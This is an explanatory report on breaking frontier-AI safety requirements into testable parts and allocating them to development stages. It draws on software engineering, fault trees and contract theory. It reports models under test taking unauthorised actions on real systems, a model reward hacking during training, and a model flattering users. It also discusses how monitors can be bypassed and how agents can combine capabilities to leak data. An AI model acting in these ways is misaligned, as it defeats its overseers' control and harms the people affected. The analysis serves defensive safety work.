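# Allocating Safety Requirements Across the Development Stages of Frontier AI

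## What it means to assign safety requirements to stages

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer builds it in stages, from collecting data to public release. A safety requirement is a condition the resulting system must satisfy, for instance that it will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Assigning safety requirements to stages means deciding, for each requirement, how much of it must hold by the end of each stage and who must show that it does.

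Software engineers face this problem with requirements such as speed and security, which depend on every part of a program. Their terms for it also apply to AI models, though imperfectly.

### How developers make and release a frontier model

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so the model learns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

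Work starts with data preparation. Developers collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want the model to learn. Nothing about the model is fixed at this point, and filtering can take little computing power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run that followed. The drawback is that developers cannot yet see the filter's effect, because there is no model to test.

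In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it acquires broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can test intermediate versions and stop or adjust the run. Casper and colleagues review evidence suggesting that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that later attempts to remove or substantially change it tend to fail.

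Post-training shapes how the model uses what it knows. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Behaviour is still fairly easy to change at this stage, partly because developers save copies of the weights during training and can return to an earlier one. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 because the model had shown signs of earning rewards without doing the assigned tasks. The company changed the training tasks and resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour began.

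Developers also build software around the model, including filters that block harmful requests and answers, and tools that let the model browse the web or run code. They can rewrite this software without retraining anything if the model runs on computers they control.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model, often as an AI agent (a model that has tools and pursues a goal with little supervision). The developer can still retrain the model, restrict its tools or switch it off. In a limited release, selected outsiders get access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to chosen partners first. The terms can differ from those of a public product. For example, Anthropic's partners have used Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against cyberattacks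 that come with the publicly available Claude Fable 5. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, whether it is in the model, the software around it or the organisation. A developer can withdraw a partner's access, but until it does, safety also depends on the partner's conduct.

After general release, a developer can still repair or withdraw a model if it has kept the weights and offers the model through an app or a programming interface. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. A developer that publishes the weights can stop offering the model, but it cannot repair or withdraw the copies that users have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which users were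 downloading more than three million times a month.

It also cannot keep the safeguards on those copies in place. A user who runs the model at home can leave out the external filters. Safeguards trained into the weights last longer, but enough further training on enough data will undo them in any model. The model without its safeguards may be nearly as capable as the best available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model from OpenAI on questions about practical know-how in risky biology.

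For this reason the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for AI companies, advises deploying models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. Its list of stages also includes giving a model new powers, such as tools or internet access, which can make the model more dangerous even without retraining or new users.

A gate is the decision, made between one stage and the next, on whether the model may go on. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a decision, delaying the start of pretraining for the company's next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He said the company would wait longer if progress by then was unsatisfactory. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, quotes Amodei calling the delay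 "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Requirements that no single team can meet

Much of what a software team delivers is features. A team asked to let users search their old conversations can design the search, build it, test it and move on. But a customer may also want the whole product to respond quickly. No team can deliver that alone, because speed depends on the database, the network, the page layout and every feature added later, and almost any team's work can reduce it.

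Speed is a crosscutting requirement, meaning that it applies to the whole system and many parts must help to meet it. *Enabling Incremental Iterative Development at Scale* (Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues, 2015), a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls these "quality attribute requirements". They qualify what the product does rather than add to it, and they are often vague when first stated. For example, a request for "good performance" doesn't specify what counts as performance or how much of it is good.

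Two safety requirements on frontier models, here labelled R1 and R2, have the same character.

R1 requires that the system give no meaningful help towards biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio et al., 2025) reported that three leading developers had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out such help. Many people contribute to meeting R1. Data teams can filter dangerous biology out of the training data, post-training teams can teach the model to refuse, and engineers can filter requests and answers. Security staff have to prevent theft of the weights, since a thief would run the model without those filters. Whoever decides how to release the model can undo much of this work by making the weights public, because a model that refuses perfectly at release may stop refusing once somebody retrains it.

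R2 requires that AI agents take no unauthorised actions, inside or outside the company. An agent that breaks into a computer system to finish a task violates it, even if nobody intended harm. Anthropic found similarly scattered causes when it reviewed incidents from the summer of 2026 in which Claude models under test had got into real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment had an open internet connection by mistake, and the model's instructions wrongly described it as having no internet access. Such tests were mostly monitored by checking a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, contributed to the model's willingness to take harmful actions.

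The company had spent the spring on a security drive, for which it reassigned roughly 150 product engineers and paused most new features. By its own account, the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A crosscutting requirement typically fails in this way, because nobody is responsible for one part of it even though many people work hard on the others.

The work for R1 and R2 is due at different times. R1 concerns what people can get out of the system, so most of the danger begins when they gain access to it, through release or theft. R2 concerns what the system does by itself, and it applies as soon as a model can act on anything real, which may be in the middle of training.

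### Refinement and allocation

A team cannot work directly on a requirement like "no unauthorised actions", just as it cannot work directly on "good performance". Ernst and colleagues divide this difficulty into two problems.

The refinement problem is to turn a broad requirement into narrower ones that developers can test individually. In their account, a good narrower requirement is small enough to test and to finish within one period of work, and useful enough to be worth having. One part of R1 might require that the training data contain almost none of the documents that specialists have flagged as useful for weapons work. Another might require that the model decline a fixed set of dangerous requests in at least a stated share of attempts.

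The allocation problem is to decide when to do each piece. Ernst and colleagues write about iterations, the repeated work periods, often a week or two long, that many software teams use to build a product. For a frontier model the natural unit is the stage, so allocation means assigning each refined requirement, at a stated level, to a stage, by the end of which it must be met. The requirement about documents belongs to data preparation and the one about refusals to post-training. The choice involves a trade-off between cost and value, and both delay and haste can cause problems. A shop that delays building a system to handle heavy traffic may have an outage during its holiday sale. A team that builds too hastily, under the constraints of the moment, may have to redo the work, which engineers call rework.

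Both problems require measurement, because without it a team cannot tell whether it has met a refined requirement, and a manager cannot tell whether postponing the requirement saved anything. A team has to revisit both problems as it works. Ernst and colleagues expect developers to return to the original goal at the end of every iteration and revise the pieces based on what they have learned. The pieces also depend on one another more than features do, which limits the order in which a team can work on them.

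Teams tend to put off such work. Customers ask for functions they can see, and Ernst and colleagues quote an earlier study by Cao and Ramesh that lists safety among the things customers ignore. The requirements are also hard to break apart and hard to value, so teams tend to favor features with obvious benefits, which leads to rework later. Ernst and colleagues base this explanation on earlier literature and did not measure the effect themselves, so it is best read as the informed opinion of people who study software projects.

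Something similar has happened at least once at an AI company. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for various faults.

### Where the comparison with software is weak

A software engineer can usually point to the code that makes a program meet a requirement. Ernst and colleagues count this link between a requirement and the piece of design that achieves it among the things a team needs to get from requirements to design. The link is less reliable in a trained model, where a developer can carry out assigned work exactly as planned and still not get the intended behaviour. Several studies that Casper and colleagues survey found that filtering the pretraining data greatly reduced what a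 model knew about dangerous biology, but another found that a filter applied to gpt-oss did not work. Casper and colleagues suspect that details of implementation matter, and they leave open whether a model might develop unsafe abilities from data that every filter had passed as harmless.

Development stages also differ from one another more than software iterations do. A software team that misses a target in one iteration can often meet it in the next with the same people and tools. A developer that doesn't filter the pretraining data has to use a different method in post-training, such as teaching the model to refuse, and that leaves the knowledge in the model.

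The final training runs of released models account for a minority of AI companies' research and development spending on computing, according to the available figures, although people often say that a single giant run dominates the cost of a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

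Pretraining differs from an ordinary software build in how late the feedback comes. Developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run, and may have to train the model again from the beginning to fix it. A large share of spending goes to experiments, which can partly address this problem because developers can try a safety measure on small models before training a large one. For much the same reason, the UK government recommends testing earlier or comparable models before training. It is uncertain how far the results carry over, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether larger models need more extensive filtering than small ones.

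The last difference is that a frontier model can cause harm before it is finished, whereas an unfinished word processor rarely endangers anyone. The UK government warned in its 2023 guide that merely developing a high-risk model could lead to harm through a leak, theft or use inside the company, and the incidents of 2026 took place during testing. This difference matters most for R2. Early in post-training, the model has not yet learned to stay within its limits, so meeting the requirement has to depend on containment. Later, evaluators deliberately switch off some safeguards to find out what the model can do, and containment has to hold without them during the test.

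## Breaking a broad safety requirement into testable parts

A safety requirement such as R1 describes something to prevent, whereas most requirements describe something a product should do (Firesmith, 2003, *Common Concepts Underlying Safety, Security, and Survivability Engineering*). The developer therefore starts refining it by naming the harm. They then work out which conditions would have to combine to produce that harm, write a requirement against each condition, and decide how strict each requirement should be.

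### From the harm to its conditions

Engineers in the aerospace and nuclear industries begin this work with a fault tree, a diagram that has an unwanted event at the top and its causes branching out below. Rausand (2005) advises specifying what the top event is and where and when it occurs, so that "fire" becomes fire in a particular reactor during normal operation. The analyst then identifies the event's immediate causes, joining them with AND if all must occur together and with OR if any one is enough. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at events that are independent of one another and have failure data.

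Failure is a better starting point than success because it is usually easier to define, according to a NASA handbook passage reprinted in the *Dependable Systems Course* (2013). A valve that does not open has plainly failed, while success comes in degrees. The AND branches deserve particular care. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that severe accidents can arise from several common and nearly harmless events, and that these combinations are often worse for safety than rare single disasters. The Anthropic incidents of summer 2026 arose this way, from several ordinary slips, such as an internet connection left open by mistake.

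For R1, the top event could be that a person completes a key step towards a biological weapon with the model's help, and could not have done so without it, at any time after training begins. There are two routes to it. On the first, the person uses the developer's own service, so the model must know the step (K), it must answer (A), and the filters must let the answer through (F). On the second, the person runs a copy of the weights. Again the model must know the step, but now the person must also have got hold of the weights (W) and trained away the refusals (T). The harm H then has this structure:

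H = K AND ((A AND F) OR (W AND T))

Prevention swaps AND and OR. If a harm needs several conditions at once, removing any one of them is enough, but if several routes lead to it, the developer has to block them all. So a developer can prevent H by removing K. Otherwise, it must block either A or F, and also either W or T. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) defines requirements in a corresponding way. Achieving a parent goal takes all the subgoals in an AND-refinement, but any one alternative is sufficient in an OR-refinement. Because real safeguards are imperfect, developers usually work on several alternatives at once. Whether the parts together make the whole system safe is a separate question.

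For R2, the top event could be that an agent acts on a real system in a way that nobody with authority has permitted, during training, testing or use. The agent may attempt this because its instructions misstate its limits (I) or because training has taught it that overstepping pays (L). Its surroundings must also allow the action (C), and nobody must stop it in time (M):

U = (I OR L) AND C AND M

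The table turns both structures into requirements. They are illustrations and do not come from any company's policy.

| | Requirement | Condition it removes |
|---|---|---|
| R1.1 | The specialists' list of key steps leaves out nothing important | None directly; R1.2 to R1.4 depend on it |
| R1.2 | The training data contain almost no documents that explain a listed step | K |
| R1.3 | The model declines requests for a listed step, however the user words them | A |
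| R1.4 | Filters stop any answer about a listed step that the model does give | F |
| R1.5 | No outsider and no single employee can copy the weights | W |
| R1.6 | The refusals survive a stated amount of further training | T |
| R2.1 | Training and test environments have no connection to outside systems except approved ones | C |
| R2.2 | An agent in use holds only the permissions its task needs | C |
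| R2.3 | The instructions describe the agent's limits correctly | I |
| R2.4 | No training task rewards a model for exceeding its limits | L |
| R2.5 | An agent stops and reports when it can finish a task only by exceeding a stated limit | The attempt itself, whatever its cause |
| R2.6 | A monitor blocks unauthorised actions before they take effect | M |

Some of these parts are outside the developer's control. Van Lamsweerde calls a goal a "requirement" if one part of the software can be responsible for it, and an "assumption" if it depends on something in the software's environment. R2.1 is an assumption when an outside evaluator runs the tests. The developer's software cannot enforce it, so a person has to check it.

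### Writing each part as a scenario

"A monitor blocks unauthorised actions" is still too vague for a tester, who needs to know which actions, where and how often. Ernst and colleagues recommend a six-part format from a textbook by Bass and colleagues. The table below applies the format to an online shop and to R2.6, with invented figures in both columns.

| Part | Online shop | R2.6 |
|---|---|---|
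| Source | A customer | An agent working for an employee |
| Stimulus | Presses "pay" | Tries to log in to a system that its task does not involve |
| Environment | During a holiday sale | Internal deployment, at night, with no person watching |
| Artifact | The checkout software | The monitoring software |
| Response | Confirms the payment | Blocks the login, suspends the agent and alerts security staff |
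| Response measure | Within 2 seconds, in 99% of cases | Before the login succeeds, in 90% of attempts |

A tester can turn this scenario almost directly into an automated test. The environment and artifact describe the set-up, the source and stimulus describe what happens, and the last two parts describe what should follow. The format has no field for the value of a requirement or the cost of meeting it. Each scenario also covers a single situation, so a developer who wrote only the one above would learn nothing about agents that delete files.

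### Setting the level

The response measure needs a number, but a single number is often too rigid. Planguage, the software engineer Tom Gilb's specification language, allows several. Ernst and colleagues illustrate it with a program's response time. The *Scale*, or unit, is seconds, and the *Meter*, or method of measurement, is the time between a user's pressing a button and the outcome. The *Minimum* acceptable result is 7 seconds, the *Plan* is 4 and the *Wish* is 2. A team can build for 7 seconds first and improve the program later.

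The Meter matters as much as the numbers. Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage* describes a user who times a report until the last line appears, while the requirement counts only the time until the report begins to appear. The developer and the user could then disagree about whether the program meets the requirement.

Here is R2.6 in the same form, again with invented numbers:

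- *Scale:* percentage of unauthorised actions that the monitor blocks before they take effect.
- *Meter:* security staff direct test agents to attempt such actions during ordinary work, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many the monitor blocks.
- *Minimum:* 90%.
- *Plan:* 99%.
- *Wish:* 99.9%.

Gilb (2005), in *How to Quantify Quality*, adds qualifiers, which attach a level to a particular time, place or group of people. The developer could use them to require 90% for agents that can only read files and 99% for agents that can change them. Gilb also separates quantifying from measuring. A trip to the moon in nine picoseconds is a clear requirement, even though nobody has measured such a trip. A developer can therefore write down the level it needs before it has a good test.

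Moving from one level to the next is an example of ratcheting, in which a team raises the required level at each iteration. Ernst and colleagues found that ratcheting was the main approach in their case studies of two software companies. Both companies were in financial services and made a series of performance improvements over several months, according to *Evolutionary Improvements of Cross-Cutting Concerns* (Bellomo, Ernst and colleagues, 2014). The teams followed no formal technique, and the researchers identified the pattern afterwards. The two cases are thin evidence for safety work because both concerned speed.

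The steps of a ratchet can also differ in difficulty much more than they appear to. Ernst and colleagues warn that making a system twice as fast may take far more than twice the work. In the R2.6 example, the monitor is allowed to miss 100 actions in 1,000 at the Minimum, 10 at the Plan and 1 at the Wish. Testing also becomes harder at each step. If the attempts are independent, showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10% takes about 30 attempts without a miss. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300, and fewer than 0.1% about 3,000.

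An online shop can open with slow pages and speed them up later, but a developer can hardly release a model to the public that answers half of all dangerous requests and improve it afterwards. The developer can still ratchet other parts of the scenario. Ernst and colleagues mention changing the source of a request from someone inside the organisation to someone outside. For R1.3, the source could at first be the company's own testers and later the public, with the required level in place before the change.

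### Other ways to divide the work

Ernst and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to divide a requirement, and several suit AI models. A team can divide by path, separating the normal course of events from the ways it can go wrong. For R1.3, separate parts could cover plain requests, requests disguised as fiction, and requests spread over several conversations. A team can also divide by role. A vaccine researcher whose identity the company has checked may need answers that an anonymous user should not get, so each role needs its own level.

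When nobody knows enough to set a level, software teams schedule a "spike", a short investigation that usually produces no code for release. R1.6 probably needs one, because a team can't promise that refusals will survive 1,000 steps of further training until it knows how many steps remove them now.

Dividing by layer is more controversial. In a web application, this means finishing the login screen, then the code that checks users, then the database query. Ernst and colleagues report that many practitioners consider this a mistake because nobody can test the whole path from screen to database until the last layer is ready. A team may also perfect the screen and then have to redo it when the database changes.

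R1.2, R1.3 and R1.4 are partly divided by layer, since they concern the data, the model and the filters. This is hard to avoid with a frontier model because the work happens in different stages. One remedy from software is a "walking skeleton", a very simple version that works from end to end. For R1, a developer could build a small model with a crude data filter, brief refusal training and a basic output filter, and let testers attack the complete system. The developer could then strengthen all the layers for one family of toxins before starting on the next. The results might not carry over to a larger model, but the test would at least expose gaps between the layers while they are still easy to close.

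### A part that resists measurement

R1.1 has no obvious response measure. Measuring what share of the key steps the specialists have listed would require a complete list to compare theirs with, and if that list existed, R1.1 would be unnecessary. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "soft goals" for goals like this, which have no clear-cut test and which a team can only try to meet within acceptable limits.

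In *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements*, Glinz (2008) suggests looking for measurable characteristics that correlate strongly with the one that matters. For R1.1, two groups of specialists could list the steps independently. Suppose one group lists 80 steps and the other 60, with 48 on both lists. The second group has then found 48 of the first group's 80, or 60%. If its 60 steps are also 60% of all the steps, the total is about 100. The combined list has 92, so about 8 are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because specialists with similar training tend to overlook the same steps.

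Glinz also accepts specification by example and checking by inspection, if everyone involved understands the examples the same way. For R1.1, the developer could give the combined list to a reviewer from another field and record any remaining doubts. Dropping R1.1 to concentrate on the parts with good metrics is risky because, as Glinz warns, a system built that way can fail completely on the neglected parts and end up worse than if nobody had quantified anything.

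### How AMLAS handles the same problem

AMLAS, a University of York method for machine learning in cars, medical devices and similar products, also starts from hazards. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Engineers first establish how the learned component could contribute to a hazard, taking into account any backup systems and human supervision. They then turn the result into quantities they can test, because they generally cannot measure risk directly from a model. In cancer screening, for example, they would set acceptable rates of correct and false alarms, using human experts' performance as a guide.

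Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They start with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver, and the number of signs a car is likely to meet in that distance. They also consider how many video frames will show each sign and how much distance the car needs to stop. From this they derive three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

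For the people who train the model, these become a single threshold of 0.90 on mean average precision. This standard score combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it places them. The model must reach the threshold across 1,728 combinations of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign, with three or four settings for each.

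AMLAS also includes a step for checking whether the detailed requirements would deliver the intended safety. Experts review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe what happens. Frontier developers could usefully copy this step, for instance by building a system that only just meets R1.2 to R1.6 and asking testers to defeat it.

The numbers are harder to copy. The 95% figure depends on an acceptable failure rate and on how often cars meet stop signs. R1 has no comparable starting point, because there is no agreed limit on how many people a model may help towards a weapon and little basis for estimating how many will try. A person who wants a weapon can also reword a request until something works, whereas fog does not adapt to a detector's weaknesses. Firesmith would class this as security, which concerns malicious harm, and reserve "safety" for accidental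 harm. R2 is closer to the cases AMLAS was designed for, although Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, not large language models.

### How refinement goes wrong

A part can be easy to test but have little to do with the harm. If a team measures R1.3 by the share of 500 fixed requests that the model refuses, a model that refuses every question that names a listed pathogen could score 100%. It would be useless to a nurse with a question about one of those pathogens, and it might still help anyone who avoids the name. Van Lamsweerde asks whether a requirement helps show that at least one goal is met. Gilb advises choosing the scale that gives the most control over the result, even if another is easier to use.

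An overall score can also hide important errors. Hawkins and colleagues observe that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign matters less than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign, though both count equally in a simple error total. A detector could also average 0.90 while missing distant signs, so Paterson and colleagues expect developers to show that a model at the threshold still satisfies the three original requirements.

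Another fault is a missing branch, as in the R1 tree above. K covers what the model learned in training, but a model with a web search tool can look up a step it never learned, so even perfect data filtering would leave the first route open. A standard checklist may not fill such gaps. Glinz counts 28 directly measurable characteristics of usability in an international standard, but they do not include the share of customers who try to track an order and fail or give up, which may be one of the most important measures for a website that serves untrained users. Data requirements can have gaps too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men, and argue that its developers should have specified a balance between the sexes.

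Finally, a vague word can remain after every round of refinement. "The model gives no meaningful help" and "the filters stop meaningful help" both repeat R1 without defining "meaningful". Glinz describes a customer who asks for a "highly available" system and means all day, every day, while the developers take it to mean 23 hours per working day. "Unauthorised" in R2 has the same problem. If an employee asks an agent to repair a program and the agent installs new software to do so, one engineer may think the request covered the installation and another may not. Someone has to settle such cases in advance, with a list of permitted actions or a rule about when the agent must ask.

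## When verified parts add up to a safe whole

A developer could meet every part of R1 and R2 at the required level and still have an unsafe system. Whether meeting them all makes the system safe depends on what kind of property safety is and how the parts connect.

Some properties pass automatically from parts to wholes. If no part of a car contains asbestos, the car contains none. Stability is different, since a car with a sound chassis and four sound wheels can still tip over on bends. A property is compositional if the whole must have it whenever each part has it and the parts fit together by stated rules.

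### Contracts between parts

Engineers usually state those rules as assume-guarantee contracts, which specify what a part guarantees if its surroundings behave in a certain way. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of a single run of a system. The assumption A contains the runs in which the surroundings do what the part needs, and the guarantee G contains the runs in which the part does what it is supposed to do. A part satisfies the contract if every run it can produce that is in A is also in G.

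*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. If a policy service supplies valid authorisation information (the assumption), the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit (the guarantee).

Contracts become useful when one part's guarantee supplies what another part assumes. Here is an invented design for R2.6, the requirement that a monitor block unauthorised actions:

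| Part | Assumption (A) | Guarantee (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The agent can run commands only through the gateway | Every command reaches the monitor before it runs |
| Monitor | Every command reaches the monitor before it runs | No command on the forbidden list runs |

If the agent can run commands only through the gateway, the gateway's assumption is true, so its guarantee holds. That guarantee is the monitor's assumption, so the monitor's guarantee holds too. Engineers say that the gateway's guarantee "discharges" the monitor's assumption. The pair now has its own contract: if the agent can run commands only through the gateway, no forbidden command runs. Engineers can reach this conclusion without testing the two parts together, but they still have to test each part and check the remaining assumption.

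Contracts also let a team replace a part. In contract theory, one contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, which is a stricter meaning of "refinement" than breaking a requirement into pieces. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) proves that if each part's new contract refines its old one, the combination of the new contracts refines the combination of the old ones. The developer could therefore install a monitor with a longer forbidden list without examining the gateway again.

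This reasoning can fail when the assumptions are circular. Suppose the gateway's assumption were instead that the monitor blocks every attempt to bypass the gateway. Each part would then depend on the other. If an agent bypassed the gateway and the monitor failed to block it, both assumptions would be false, yet neither part would have broken its contract.

### When an assumption is false

Suppose the agent finds a second way to run commands. The gateway's contract requires nothing in such a run, so the gateway satisfies it whatever happens, and the monitor satisfies its own contract for the same reason. If a forbidden command then runs, an audit of the two parts will find no fault in either. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls such a guarantee vacuous. The open internet connection in the Anthropic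 incidents of summer 2026 made an assumption false in much the same way.

One remedy is to monitor the assumptions as well. Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against a set of contracts. It distinguishes between violations of a guarantee by the agent and violations of an assumption by its surroundings, and in live use it blocks the action in either case. But it can only check what is visible at the interface between the agent and its tools. To detect commands that bypass the gateway, the developer would need another source, such as the computer's own record of what ran.

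### Contracts that hold most of the time

Few parts of an AI system satisfy a contract in every run, so a probabilistic contract adds a lower limit on how often the part does. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for combining two such limits. If the gateway satisfies its contract in at least 99% of runs and the monitor in at least 95%, then at most 6% of runs contain a failure, and both parts satisfy their contracts in at least 94%. In general, if the two limits are p₁ and p₂, the combined limit is p₁ + p₂ − 1, whether or not the failures are independent.

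The limits usually come from tests, so each holds only with a certain confidence. If the two sets of tests are independent, the confidences multiply, so two limits with 95% confidence each give a combined limit with about 90% confidence.

The guarantee weakens quickly as parts are added. If ten parts each work in at least 99% of runs, all ten work together in at least 90%. For 100 such parts, the rule gives a lower limit of zero, which guarantees nothing. Bensalem and colleagues describe a more precise calculation, which multiplies the first part's success rate by the second part's success rate in the runs where the first succeeded. These rates are hard to estimate for a language model. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so standard statistics for independent samples do not apply. The developer also has to estimate the rates again whenever it changes the model.

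Vin and colleagues tried their method on a simplified emergency braking system in a simulated car. The manufacturers of the distance sensors guaranteed that the sensors were accurate in some conditions, such as clear air for the laser. The researchers could therefore prove that the perception system was accurate in those conditions and use their tests on the others. This gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole car with the same amount of computing.

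Such a percentage depends on the mix of situations the tester simulates, so it is much weaker evidence for R1, where attackers adapt, than for driving in bad weather.

### Layered safeguards

The gateway and the monitor must both work. The model's refusals (R1.3) and the output filter (R1.4) are backups for each other, so a dangerous answer gets out only if both fail to stop it. Suppose testers send 10,000 dangerous requests and each safeguard misses 5% of them. The refusals miss 500, and the number of dangerous answers that get out depends on how many of those 500 the filter also misses.

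If the two safeguards are independent, the filter misses 5% of the 500, which is 25 requests, or 0.25% of the total. If it misses 40% of the 500, 200 get through, or 2% of the total. If it misses exactly the same requests as the first safeguard, all 500 get through and the filter adds no protection. The filter's overall miss rate is 5% in all three cases, so testing each safeguard separately cannot show which case applies.

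Overlap has the opposite effect when both parts must work, as the last column shows for two parts that each fail in 5% of cases:

| How the failures overlap | Both fail (matters for backups) | At least one fails (matters when both must work) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Second fails in 40% of the first's failures | 2% | 8% |
| Always | 5% | 5% |

The 40% is only an illustration, but there is good reason to expect some overlap. Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers built on the same language model may fail together, and that using different models only partly solves the problem because leading models share much of their training data. Ignoring the overlap makes the estimate too pessimistic in their architecture, where every layer must hold, but too optimistic for a refusal and a filter, where either one can prevent the harm.

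The developer can measure the overlap by running the filter on the answers that the model should have refused. In a test of 1,000 dangerous requests, the model would answer about 50. If the filter then missed two or three of those answers, the layers would look independent, but if it missed 20, that would suggest a serious overlap. The difference matters a great deal against a persistent attacker. If each of 100 attempts had a separate 0.25% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 22%. At 2% per attempt, that chance rises to about 87%.

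### Two safe agents, one unsafe pair

Suppose a company uses two agents. One can read confidential customer records (capability *a*) but has no internet connection. The other can publish web pages (capability *b*) but cannot read the records. Leaking the records takes both capabilities, so neither agent can do it alone and each passes a safety check. If the company gives them a shared folder, the first can copy the records into it and the second can publish them.

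*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a formal version of this pattern. Let V be a finite set of capabilities. A rule (S, T), where S and T are subsets of V, means that having every capability in S gives every capability in T. For any set A of capabilities, the closure cl(A) is the smallest set that contains A and to which the rules add nothing. Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities. The safe region R(F) consists of every set A for which cl(A) contains no member of F.

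The theorem is that R(F) is not always closed under union, so two sets A and B can both be in R(F) even though A ∪ B is not.

The proof is one example. Let V = {*a*, *b*, *f*} and F = {*f*}, with a single rule that *a* and *b* together give *f*. Then cl({*a*}) = {*a*} and cl({*b*}) = {*b*}, so both sets are safe. But cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *f*}, which contains the forbidden capability.

The theorem assumes that a capability is either present or absent, that no agent loses one after gaining it, and that agents working together pool everything they have. At least one rule must also require two or more capabilities jointly. If every rule required only one, the union of two safe sets would always be safe. Even under these assumptions, many pairs of safe agents remain safe together, which is why the theorem includes the words "in general".

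Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation is old in logic and computer security, and offers the theorem as a precise version for AI agents. Joint requirements are common in such systems, and Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 records of multi-tool tasks. But these were ordinary tasks, so the figure does not show how often a combination is dangerous.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a related theorem in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They fix a class of dangerous programs and call a system safe if none of its agents ever asks a computer to run one. They then prove that there is no pass-or-fail test of individual agents such that every two-agent system is safe on all inputs exactly when both of its agents pass.

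### How much the theorems rule out

Both theorems show that checking components separately cannot, in general, guarantee that the whole system is safe. Spera goes further and says that better component design cannot fix this. That is true when the checks ignore an agent's surroundings, but a contract can state assumptions about them. The agent that reads customer records is safe assuming that nothing with access to its output can publish it. A developer who had written this assumption down could have noticed that the shared folder makes it false.

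The theorems also don't rule out checking the whole system. This is simple in Spera's model, where a checker pools the capabilities of all the agents, applies the rules until they add no new capabilities, and looks for a forbidden one. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the rule list. The hard part is writing a complete list, the same problem the specialists face in R1.1.

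Franco and Gershenson prove that a procedure can decide whether a whole system is safe if its agents have fixed limits on memory and on the running time of their tools, and if a computer can recognise the dangerous programs. However, this can take an enormous amount of computation, because a system of three agents with a million possible states each could have up to 10^18 states.

Restricting how agents communicate is often more practical. If a program keeps everything except order numbers out of the shared folder, the two agents no longer pool all their capabilities, so Spera's theorem does not apply to them.

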